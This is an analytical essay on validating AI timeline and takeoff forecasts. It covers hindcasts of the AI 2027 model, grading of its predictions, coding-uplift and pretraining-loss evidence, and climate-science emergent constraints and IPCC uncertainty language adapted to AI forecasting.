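The timelines model behind *AI 2027* shows how testing a model against the past can be useful. The model included a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research. In the version that extrapolates time horizons, the multiplier started at a median of about 1.1, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 8.5. Between those points, the code raised the multiplier by a constant percentage for each unit of progress.

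titotal ran the formula backwards and found multipliers below 1 for earlier years. That would mean AI had been slowing research down compared with using no AI at all, which contradicted the builders' own estimates.

Lifland had meant the code to apply constant percentage growth only to the part of the multiplier that AI adds, which is the multiplier minus one. The table compares the two formulas. Progress is measured in months at the 2024 pace, and a superhuman coder is 60 such months away, which is roughly the model's median.

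| Point on the path | Multiplier in the published code | Multiplier as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 months before the start | 0.14x | 1.001x |
| 12 months before the start | 0.73x | 1.04x |
| Start | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| Halfway to a superhuman coder | 3.1x | 1.9x |
| Superhuman coder | 8.5x | 8.5x |

The two formulas give the same values for today and for the end of the forecast, so checking only those values would not have revealed the error. It is obvious in the values for the past, but not in those for the middle of the forecast. If the multiplier applied to all progress, those 60 months of work would take 23 months under the published formula and 32 under the intended one. In the full model, fixing the bug delayed the median date by nine months.

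titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found other problems too. All the fixes together, including a few small ones by the builders, moved the median with Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. AI Futures Project paid each critic $500.

Whether an error of that size matters depends on what someone uses the model for. Lifland gives the example of a person who might reasonably go to law school despite a 10 percent chance that human-level AI arrives first. The builders said they aimed to show that 2027 was plausible, and 30 percent is enough for that. But a company deciding whether its security must be ready within two years needs to know which of the two percentages is right.

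The fixes improved the program but may not have made its forecast more accurate. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, so the uncorrected date may turn out to be closer than the corrected one. If so, the uncorrected program would have come close by luck, probably because other errors in the model offset the known one.

### What the builders think hindcasts can show

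AI Futures Project thinks hindcasts are useful but shouldn't be decisive. Its time horizon data form a single noisy series that combines three benchmarks with different properties. The group gives the earliest AI systems little weight because the tasks used to measure them were so different. It also notes that trends can change, so even a perfect fit to the past guarantees little. There are no measurements of the research multiplier, so the model's builders compared the corrected formula with the average of six people's estimates, collected before they looked at the result.

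The correction also changed which growth curve fitted past time horizons better. With the bug, the exponential fitted fairly well and the superexponential poorly. Without it, the superexponential fitted well and the exponential missed the three earliest points. The bug had slowed past progress in the model, which happened to compensate for the exponential's short doubling time. The builders admit that the superexponential's good fit was largely luck, since they hadn't tested it before publication.

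This supports the builders' caution about using hindcasts to choose between curves. A hindcast tests the growth curve, the research multiplier and the code at once, so an error in one can make another look right or wrong. But that caution is a weak reason to skip hindcasts, because the builders say they would have found the bug if they had run one before publishing.

### Feedback is hard to see before 2025

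Thomas Kwa raises the more basic problem that a model of AI speeding up AI research can hardly be tested on years before 2025, because AI did so little of the research then.

In Kwa's own model, with parameters at the midpoints of their ranges and effective compute growing at its January 2026 rate throughout, AI sped up software progress by about 1 percent in January 2023 and 5 percent in January 2025. Estimates of past software progress are far too rough to reveal effects of that size, so two models could reproduce the 2019 to 2024 record equally well while differing completely in how AI feeds back into software progress.

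METR's assessment of Anthropic is therefore especially valuable. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The 1.7x figure comes from these two estimates.

The same midpoint values give a speedup of about 1.2x for software in November 2026. Overall progress speeds up by only about 1.1x, because AI doesn't increase the supply of chips in this model. With every relevant parameter at the fast end of its range, the overall speedup is about 1.5x. If 1.7x is right, Kwa's model is missing something, perhaps research taste.

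But the evidence isn't strong enough to reject the model. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, and at the low end AI would account for only about 1.2x, which Kwa's model can produce. The assessment also covers only one company, and METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's faster progress may not be due to AI doing research. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, that the company may be getting a one-time gain from training its models to reason. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's change to AI doing research, because AI agents weren't good enough yet.

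Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lends some support to this reading of the 2024 change. Three of its four measures of ability showed acceleration. The fourth was based on a benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The new training methods had not focused on such conditions, which may be why progress there didn't speed up.

The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that superintelligence would arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds. A one-time gain would instead leave Anthropic improving at a faster but steady rate. One more model above the old trend would fit both explanations, but the next few models should help decide between them, because compounding feedback would keep making the line steeper.

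### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to test than most forecasts because it makes many specific predictions. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that specific ones are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. If reality takes 12 months to get as far as the scenario did in nine, its pace is 75 percent. The paper's February 2026 estimate of the overall pace was about 65 percent, but individual results varied widely.

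| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Time horizon, against the timelines model's central path | 100% pace | 104% pace |
| Time horizon, against the graph published with the scenario | 100% pace | 66% pace |

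The last two rows compare the same data with two versions of the forecast. The graph didn't come from the timelines model. Its makers meant each doubling of the time horizon to take 15 percent less time than the last, but a coding error applied the 15 percent reduction to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. The time horizon's growth was therefore either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which curve is used as the prediction.

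The overall score also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them into categories first gave 58 to 66 percent, while averaging them individually gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. By August 2026, AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, but it had stopped counting its mid-2025 benchmark predictions. These included the SWE-bench prediction, which had a poor result, so some of the improvement may come from the change in method.

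The grading is good evidence against the view that AI progress was about to stall, but it is much less useful for choosing between growth curves. Suppose the scenario's time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, while the real time horizon keeps doubling every 4.5 months. After 16 months, roughly the time from the scenario's publication to the August grading, real progress would have averaged 88 percent of the scenario's pace. If the real doubling time were six months, it would have averaged 69 percent. Steady exponential growth could therefore produce almost any score in the reported range.

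The change in the score over time is more informative. If progress followed the 4.5-month exponential, its pace would fall from 92 percent of the scenario's after one year to 71 percent after three, as the gap between the two curves widened. A constant score would suggest that progress is following a curve of the same shape as the scenario's, but more slowly. Forecasters who expect progress to continue at 75 percent of the scenario's pace are assuming that the shape is the same, and two gradings made six months apart with different methods can't confirm it.

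Some of the graded quantities are also hard to measure. In both gradings, AI's contribution to software research was well behind schedule, partly because the team had lowered its estimate for early 2025. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment that AI's effect on progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Either the acceleration was very sudden or some of the earlier estimates were too low.

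*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) grades the scenario much more harshly, using data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the scenario's time horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier.

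This comparison casts doubt on the step from METR's measure to an Automated Coder, which has to do the messy work too. It doesn't show that the forecast of the measure itself was wrong, since *AI 2027* predicted performance on METR's kind of task. A 111-fold gap is almost seven doublings, or about two and a half years at 4.5 months per doubling. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. But a short horizon in real work doesn't rule out the acceleration METR reported, because AI can speed up research a lot while people still divide the work into short tasks.

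### Scoring forecasts for 2026

A forecast with a date and a number is easier to score than a scenario. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon (at 50 percent success) would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within about two months, METR had estimated roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, so more than half of the doublings Cotra had predicted for the year had already happened.

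In its April update, AI Futures Project responded to the same evidence. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The shorter doubling times follow fairly directly from the measurements, but the lower requirement is a judgement about what the measurements mean, which better scores on the same tasks can't test.

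Results like these favour a fast doubling time over METR's long-run average of seven months, but they can't distinguish a fast exponential from a curve that is still getting steeper. The measurements are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

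Scoring models on how fast the time horizon grows is therefore safer than scoring them on its exact length. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, that factor could make a forecast of when a particular horizon is reached look more than five months early or late, even if the forecast growth rate was exactly right.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

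In November 2026, OpenAI released a longer record that outsiders can use to test models. It covers *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a language model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI measured 13 of its language models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

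Standard *scaling laws*, the formulas that relate loss to training computation, would suggest that loss falls more and more slowly when effective compute grows at a steady rate. In these formulas, loss is a fixed minimum plus a part that shrinks by a constant percentage with each tenfold increase in effective compute. If that part starts at 1.00 and shrinks by 10 percent each time, the first three tenfold increases reduce loss by 0.100, 0.090 and 0.081.

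The break counts against any model in which OpenAI's effective compute kept growing steadily and the old scaling law still held, but it doesn't show what changed. AI may have found better training methods, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI could have applied a backlog of human ideas and unused computation within a few months. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

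gw regards this as the explanation that others have to beat, which seems reasonable, because the break coincides with that model. The two accounts also predict different things. A backlog runs out, so the fall in loss should slow again once OpenAI has caught up. If AI research is causing the fall, it should continue or get faster. Thirteen models, with only a few after the break, can't yet settle this.

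The shape of the curve may be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Toby Ord raised this concern and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. It also mentions a worry that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but thinks it possible.

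Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. AI Futures Project uses 15 points a year as the current rate of progress, so the 22-point gap represents about a year and a half.

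The choice of measure can change whether a forecast counts as accurate. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A forecaster scored only on loss would have done well by predicting near-stagnation over that period, even though AI improved enormously. A model of takeoff needs to predict loss and capability separately, because better pretraining and better reinforcement learning may speed up research by different amounts.

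### When a forecast changes the outcome

People respond to climate projections, so a forecast can affect the event it describes. This is called *reflexivity*. Hansen's 1988 scenarios were too warm partly because countries sharply cut their use of CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty agreed after scientists warned about the ozone layer.

An AI forecast can make the outcome it predicts less likely or more likely. Lifland and colleagues follow their November forecast with a call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. If governments and companies respond, AI able to replace the best researchers might not arrive in 2027 even if the forecast was a good one. A forecast of rapid progress could instead persuade investors to pay for more chips, which would help it come true.

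Reflexivity can also contaminate the evidence. In April 2026, AI Futures Project gave some weight to the views of AI company researchers who expected automated research soon. But titotal records that members of the group had given a talk at OpenAI after *AI 2027* came out, and that almost a million people had visited its website. Some of those researchers may have got their dates partly from the group itself.

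Using a measure to control AI development can also change what it measures. Kaplan describes a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that this would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. Loss would then understate progress more than before, and a forecasting model calibrated on the old relation between loss and ability would fail for a reason unrelated to its equations.

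The AI Futures Project's forecasts are conditional on no deliberate slowdown. If a predicted milestone arrives late, forecasters can therefore almost always blame a law, lawsuit or voluntary limit that slowed someone down. They should specify in advance which events would count as a slowdown and how they would measure the delay. If a policy mainly restricts chips, they can put the reduced supply into the model and score the resulting prediction.

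## Emergent constraints and what could play that part for AI

A good score on past data helps a forecast only if the quantity scored is related to the quantity forecast. Climate scientists have therefore searched for present-day quantities that help predict future ones. An *emergent constraint* is a relation, found across many models, between something measurable now and a future quantity. Measuring the first in the real world narrows the forecast of the second. The relation is called "emergent" because it appears only when the results of different models are compared.

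### The method

Suppose M models each give a value x for something observable today and a value y for the future quantity. The researcher plots one point per model and fits a straight line, y = a + bx. The points scatter around the line with variance s². Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, give the variance of a prediction at any x as

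σ²(x) = s² × [1 + 1/M + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xₘ − x̄)²]

where x̄ is the models' average x. The 1 in the brackets is for the scatter of individual models, and 1/M is for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term is for uncertainty about its slope, and it grows as x moves away from the middle of the models.

Next, the researcher measures x in the real world and gets x₀, with some error. The forecast is

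P(y | x₀) = ∫ P(y | x) P(x | x₀) dx

The integral averages the line's predictions over the possible true values of x, weighting each by its probability. If the errors are normal and σ² is roughly constant, the result is a normal distribution with mean a + bx₀ and variance σ² + b²σₓ², where σₓ is the standard deviation of the measurement error.

The method works only if the relation is tight and the measurement error is small compared with the differences between models. The models must also disagree, since otherwise there is no line to fit. The method also assumes that the same relation holds in the real world as in the models, which the regression cannot test.

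### Snow

The best example is *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback* (Hall and Qu, 2006). Snow reflects sunlight, so when warming melts it, the darker ground absorbs more and warms further. The strength of this feedback differed by a factor of three across 17 climate models, and measuring it directly would take a century.

But snow also melts every spring. For each model, Hall and Qu calculated how much the reflectivity of northern land falls from April to May per degree of seasonal warming, and compared this with the fall per degree between the twentieth and twenty-second centuries. The seasonal values explained 92 percent of the variance in the long-term ones. The slope of the fitted line was close to one, so a model's spring feedback is almost equal to its climate feedback.

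Nearly 20 years of satellite data then gave the real spring value. The feedback was close to this value in three models, significantly too weak in eleven, and too strong in three. Hall and Qu caution that the satellites measure reflectivity at a single wavelength, which may introduce errors. But the weakest models could be right only if the satellites were showing twice the real springtime fall in reflectivity.

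This constraint works because snow responds to warmth within weeks, and by the same physical process whether the warmth comes from the season or from carbon dioxide. *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6* finds the relation as strong in CMIP6 as in earlier generations of models. But the models' spring feedback values were still about as spread out as in CMIP5, because a few models continued to simulate snow badly. Hall and Qu had hoped that modellers would use the constraint to fix such errors.

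### A theory that stopped working

Climate sensitivity is harder to constrain because many feedbacks contribute to it. In 2018, Peter Cox and co-authors proposed a constraint based on the year-to-year variation in global temperature. If the feedbacks that restore the planet's balance are weak, random weather pushes the temperature further, it takes longer to return, and carbon dioxide also causes more warming.

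*Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints (2018)* describes the approach as a form of hypothesis testing. The researcher derives the relation from a simple model first, and only then looks for it in the complex ones. Here the simple model treats the planet as a single box that stores heat, and gives

sensitivity = √2 × (Q / σ_Q) × Ψ

Q is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, and σ_Q is the strength of the random weather. Ψ combines the size of temperature fluctuations with how long they last, and can be calculated from temperature records. If Q and σ_Q are about the same in every model, sensitivity is proportional to Ψ. Across 16 CMIP5 models, the correlation between sensitivity and Ψ was 0.77. Combining this relationship with the temperature record gave a sensitivity of 2.8 ± 0.6 °C (a 66 percent range).

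Several groups objected. Some showed that the method for removing long-term trends left in some of the response to volcanoes and greenhouse gases, and that better methods weakened the relation slightly. Cox and co-authors accepted this but argued that influences common to all the models help, because more sensitive models respond more to them. Others doubted that a one-box model could represent the climate. *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and colleagues, 2024) answers that more realistic two-box models give nearly the same straight line, but a 2020 paper by James Annan and co-authors found that the line fails once a deep ocean is added.

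Results from the next generation of models, CMIP6, weakened the case for the relation more than the critics had. Although the relation had a respectable theory behind it, Williamson and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.31 in CMIP6. They traced the failure to σ_Q, which researchers had treated as constant. It was unrelated to sensitivity in CMIP5 but correlated with it in CMIP6. Allowing for σ_Q restores the relation, but observations of σ_Q are too uncertain for the relation to constrain sensitivity.

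### Correlations found by searching

Many other constraints have had less theory behind them. Climate models produce hundreds of variables, and some will correlate with sensitivity by chance, as Peter Caldwell and co-authors demonstrated with statistical tests in 2014. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example in which each "model" is a list of 100 random numbers. These 100 variables form 4,950 pairs, and many of the pairs correlate strongly when the set of models is small.

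In 2018, Caldwell's group examined 19 published constraints on climate sensitivity and judged only four credible. The rest had no plausible mechanism or could not be tested by the group's method. The 19 were also far from separate pieces of evidence, because many of the observables tracked the same uncertain process, the way clouds reflect sunlight as the planet warms.

Schlund and colleagues tested 11 constraints on CMIP6, which nobody had used to derive them. Eight had been statistically significant at the 5 percent level in CMIP5, but only three of those eight were still significant in CMIP6. For one constraint, which uses errors in tropical rainfall, the odds of arising by chance rose from about 1 in 800 to 4 in 5. Another changed direction, so that models with a higher x now had lower sensitivity. The constrained ranges widened by 51 percent on average. Two constraints improved, including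 one that had looked worthless in CMIP5.

Shared code makes the statistics look better than they are, because the formulas treat every model as a separate data point. A 2021 paper by Benjamin Sanderson and co-authors discusses how models can also end up with the same structural errors because modellers develop them using the same observations. A constraint cannot reveal such an error if every model has it.

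Hall, Cox and colleagues propose three tests for an emergent constraint in *Progressing Emergent Constraints on Future Climate Change*. It should have a plausible mechanism, further work should verify that the mechanism operates in the models, and the relation should appear in models other than those used to find it. The snow constraint passes all three. A constraint based on the difference in cloud cover between the tropics and the southern mid-latitudes held in both CMIP5 and CMIP6, but Caldwell's group found no plausible mechanism for it. Passing only the third test is weak support, because new climate models reuse so much from old ones.

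### Coding uplift

For AI, the future quantity could be takeoff time, the time from an Automated Coder (AC) to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The most obvious quantity to measure today is coding uplift. The table lists the main evidence.

| Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's trial with early-2025 tools | Programmers 19% slower with AI | Old tools |
| Anthropic staff survey, September 2025 | Median 1.25x | Self-reported, by very heavy users of its coding tool |
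| METR's later study | 1.04x to 1.2x | People who expected AI to help were less likely to take part |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | Average 4x | Self-reported |
| Code merged at Anthropic, 2026 | 8x as much per person per day | More code is not the same as more progress |

METR's *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates, includes two attempts to use other records. Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in merged code implies that coding agents alone give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2x. Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with a coding agent to look for an upper limit on the gain. The transcripts show what the AI did, but not whether anyone would have attempted the task without it.

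Of these methods, only a randomised trial compares similar work with and without AI, but trials are slow and their volunteers are unusual. Surveys are quick, but programmers judge their own speed badly, and in METR's first trial they overestimated it by a factor of nearly 1.5.

AI Futures Project argues that such bias matters less for the doubling time of uplift minus one, unless the bias is growing. Between the two Anthropic surveys, uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one every two months. (Correcting for an unusually strong model makes it about 3.5 months.) But even a constant bias can matter a lot when uplift is close to 1, which makes the September survey a poor starting point. If staff overstated their speed by 20 percent both times, the true values were 1.04x and 3.3x, and the doubling time was 1.2 months. If they overstated it as much as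 the programmers in METR's trial did, the first value was below 1 and the doubling time is undefined.

Kwa's model gives an exact mechanism linking this doubling time to automation. Rearranging its formula for the automated share f gives

1 / (1 − f) − 1 = (C × S / E)^v

The left side is uplift minus one. Since E is fixed, it grows in proportion to effective compute (C × S) raised to the power v. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as it did in January 2026, Kwa's range for v implies that uplift minus one doubles every 4.9 to 13.6 months. The AI Futures forecasters' typical estimate of five months is at the fast end of this range, and the survey figure of 3.5 months is below it. The comparison is rough because Kwa's share covers all AI research, and coding will probably be automated sooner than the rest.

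To go from 50 to 99 percent automation, the quantity "uplift minus one" has to double 6.6 times. Each extra month of doubling time therefore adds 6.6 months to the transition, as long as effective compute keeps growing at the same rate. This relation is strong, but it concerns timelines. In the AI Futures Model, the speed of takeoff after the Automated Coder depends mostly on research taste, which coding uplift doesn't measure. Schlund and colleagues conclude that a constraint aimed at one process should be treated as constraining that process, not climate sensitivity as a whole. By the same reasoning, coding uplift mainly constrains the automation of coding.

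The doubling time also combines two effects. It is short if each gain in effective compute automates a lot of work, or if effective compute is growing quickly because companies are buying chips. Only the first effect would continue if the chip supply stopped growing. If models differ in both, the relation between doubling time and takeoff can disappear, much as the Cox relation did when σ_Q began to vary.

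### The share of research tasks automated

Kwa's starting range for this share, 25 to 50 percent, corresponds to an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. METR suggests estimating the share from transcripts of real work, with one AI judging whether each task succeeded and another judging how hard it was. Success is difficult to judge. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' solutions that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. If the AI judging success were as lenient as those tests, a measured share of 50 percent would mean a true share of about 25 percent, an error as wide as Kwa's entire range.

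The other suggested methods are to run uplift trials or ask employees about their uplift, then use a model to convert the result into the share of tasks that AI does. An uplift of 4x means a share of 75 percent under Kwa's formula, but only 60 percent if tasks can substitute for one another slightly, as in the AI Futures Model. A regression across these two models would then have different values of x for the same observation because the models' equations differ.

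The share of work that AI can do matters for takeoff in almost every model with gradual automation, including the Full Takeoff Model, GATE and Kwa's. The work AI can't do is limited by human speed, so research speeds up as this remainder shrinks. The share's rate of change is more informative than its level. METR's note proposes measuring that rate by giving older AI systems the tasks that people now give newer ones, or by listing what gets automated each year. The first method is probably better, because a constant error in judging success would partly cancel when old and new systems are compared on the same tasks.

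Extrapolating the share to full automation is risky, however. In their 2020 review, Williamson and colleagues warn that a constraint may stop working if the climate passes a tipping point, after which different feedbacks dominate. Automating the last human task could be such a point for AI, because people still limit the pace of research at 99 percent automation and stop doing so only at 100 percent.

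### Substitutability of computation and labour

If AI labour grows faster than the supply of chips, research may stall, depending on how well labour can replace computation. This substitutability affects takeoff in every model with a CES function, and the mechanism is clear. However, the measurements are poor, since Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same dataset.

More data from today's companies may not help much, because the formulas barely differ under present conditions. If labour grew tenfold while computation stayed fixed, and the two had equal weights, 1 percent more labour would still add 0.50 percent to research output under a Cobb-Douglas function. It would add 0.41 percent with the AI Futures Model's ρ of −0.15, and only 0.01 percent with a ρ of −2. A reasonably good experiment could therefore rule out a severe bottleneck, but could hardly distinguish a mild one from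 none.

A company could run such an experiment by randomly giving some research teams less computation for a few months and comparing the teams' results. Waiting for evidence without an experiment is less promising. In Kwa's runs that reach 99 percent automation around 2034, computation per human or AI worker stays near today's level. It falls a lot only in the faster runs, so the most informative data would arrive after takeoff had begun.

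### Returns to software research

The returns to software research, meaning how much software improves for a given increase in research effort, have the strongest mechanism of the four candidates. Kwa's model, the AI Futures Model, and Davidson and Houlden's model all depend on these returns, which determine whether progress can accelerate without new chips. As with snow, the process researchers can study today is much the same as the one that matters later.

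The usual method compares the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency. In Kwa's equations, if software efficiency grows at a steady rate, then

β = growth rate of research output / growth rate of software efficiency

with both rates on a logarithmic scale. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, more staff and chips raise research output 2.24-fold a year. If software efficiency grows fivefold a year, β is 0.50. But it is 0.73 if the true figure is threefold and 0.35 if it is tenfold. Kwa names the measurement of software progress as one of the two main uncertainties in forecasting timelines, and this calculation shows why it matters for takeoff too.

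Even a precise value from human research with a growing supply of chips would be a weaker guide to AI research with a fixed supply than spring snowmelt is to how snow responds to global warming.

Snow also melts every year, so Hall and Qu could average out the noise. AI progress has no annual cycle, but companies repeatedly start using new models in their own research. Comparing the pace of research before and after each deployment, across several companies, would be the closest equivalent to measuring a seasonal cycle. Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. They recommend that companies track it in standard formats, but note that competition makes each company reluctant to go first.

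### Six models are very few

Even with perfect measurements, AI forecasters would have few models to put on the plot. The standard test asks how often a correlation at least as strong as the one found would arise by chance if there were no real relation. This probability is the p-value. With correlation r and M models, the test uses

t = r × √(M − 2) / √(1 − r²)

For six models, t must exceed 2.78 to reach p < 0.05, which requires a correlation above 0.81 (or below −0.81).

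Suppose a researcher tries 20 observables, all unrelated to takeoff. On average, one will pass this test anyway. If the observables are independent, the chance of at least one false hit is 64 percent. Keeping that chance near 5 percent means requiring p < 0.0025 for each.

| Number of models | Correlation needed for one observable | Correlation needed when searching 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
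| 6 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 17 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

A search with six AI models would need a relation as tight as Hall and Qu's, the best in climate science, which had a correlation of 0.96. Because the AI models are closely related, six of them may provide only as much information as four independent ones, in which case hardly any real relation would be strong enough. Researchers should name one or two observables and explain the mechanism before looking at any results.

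The relation could pass the test and still be unreliable. The following table illustrates this with six invented models. In the first five, greater coding uplift goes with faster takeoff. In model F, coding speeds up just as quickly, but research then has to wait for chips.

| Model | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Takeoff time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 months | 0.6 years |
| B | 4 months | 0.9 years |
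| C | 5 months | 1.0 years |
| D | 6 months | 1.4 years |
| E | 7 months | 1.6 years |
| F | 4 months | 5.0 years |

Across models A to E, the correlation between doubling time and takeoff time is 0.99, and each extra month of doubling time adds a quarter of a year to takeoff time. If someone measures the real doubling time as 4 ± 1 months, the formula gives a takeoff time of 0.85 ± 0.26 years. The five models alone had a standard deviation of 0.4 years, so the measurement seems to have reduced the uncertainty. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from measuring the doubling time, and an exact measurement would reduce the uncertainty in takeoff time to 0.08 years.

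With model F included, the correlation is −0.06. The same measurement now gives an estimate of 1.8 ± 2.0 years, which is less precise than the spread of the six models alone.

A researcher could fairly drop F as an outlier only with separate evidence that chip supply will not slow research. F is the only model in the set that includes this bottleneck, so it is the only one that can be used to test whether the relation depends on having enough chips. The other five agree because they all leave the bottleneck out.

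One unusual model can also create a relation. Five models might have doubling times around five months and takeoff times around one year, with no correlation between the two. Adding a sixth with a doubling time of 14 months and a takeoff time of three years can raise the correlation to 0.97. Kwa's slowest parameter values imply a doubling time of about 14 months, so a real set of AI models could easily contain such a model.

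### Why calibrating one model is different

The AI Futures Model already uses uplift data, but only to calibrate a single model. Its coding module has three parameters: today's uplift, how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed, and the level of ability that counts as an Automated Coder. Estimates of today's uplift and its doubling time determine all three. In the median case, uplift is 32x when AI reaches the Automated Coder level. The model's builders think the true figure is lower, because the model doesn't account for coding tasks that AI can do, but less efficiently than people.

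This calibration finds the parameter values that fit the uplift data if the equations are right. An emergent constraint would test whether the uplift data imply the same thing in models with different equations. The team's November 2026 update, which kept only the runs with a speedup of about 1.7x, was closer to an emergent constraint because it used a measurement to select among thousands of runs. But every run had the same equations, so the relation between today's speedup and later dates was built in.

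A correlation found by varying one model's parameters can be misleading. Varying the parameters of one Met Office model produced a strong correlation between a cloud feedback and climate sensitivity, but the correlation was absent across models from different centres. Williamson and colleagues note in their review that relations fixed by a model's equations are easy to find when only a few of its parameters vary.

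They suggest combining the two kinds of ensemble by varying the parameters of several structurally different models. This suits AI forecasting well because the models take little computing power to run. A researcher could run Kwa's model, the AI Futures Model and a few others thousands of times each, plot uplift doubling time against takeoff time, and fit a separate line to each model. If the lines nearly coincided, the relation would not depend on which of those model structures was used. If they didn't, the distance between them at the measured doubling time would show how much structural uncertainty the measurement leaves.

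The runs would have to come from models not yet calibrated to uplift. If every team fits its model to the same surveys and trials, all the models will have the same uplift today, and there will be no differences to fit a line to.

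## Reporting what the models leave out

An emergent constraint can only narrow disagreement among the models. If every model leaves out the same process, someone has to judge how much that process could matter and tell readers. The IPCC has written rules for this, while AI forecasters do it informally.

### Likelihood and confidence

In 2010, Michael Mastrandrea and co-authors wrote a guidance note for the scientists who draft IPCC reports. It gives each likelihood term a fixed range of probabilities.

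| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

A separate scale, from very low to very high *confidence*, describes how well founded a finding is. Authors assign it by judging the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how far it agrees. A 60 percent chance of rain based on decades of records and a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 express the same probability, but a good argument could quickly lower the second to 40 percent.

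The note also covers how precise authors should be. If scientists know only the direction of a change, authors should give the direction and no number. As knowledge improves, they can give an order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability, and finally a full distribution. AI forecasters usually start with the full distribution, because a Monte Carlo simulation produces one even when nobody knows enough to justify it.

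### Going beyond the model results

For its fifth assessment, in 2013, the IPCC took the range containing the middle 90 percent of model results on each emissions pathway. On one middle pathway, the range was 1.1 to 2.6 °C of warming by the end of the century. The IPCC called this range only *likely*, to allow for uncertainties the spread of the models doesn't capture.

That can be a big correction. If errors are normally distributed and the true probability is exactly 66 percent, the real standard deviation is 1.7 times the models' own, and about two thirds of the variance comes from outside the model results. A true 90 percent range would then be about 0.6 to 3.1 °C. (The correction could also be smaller, since "likely" covers anything from 66 to 100 percent.)

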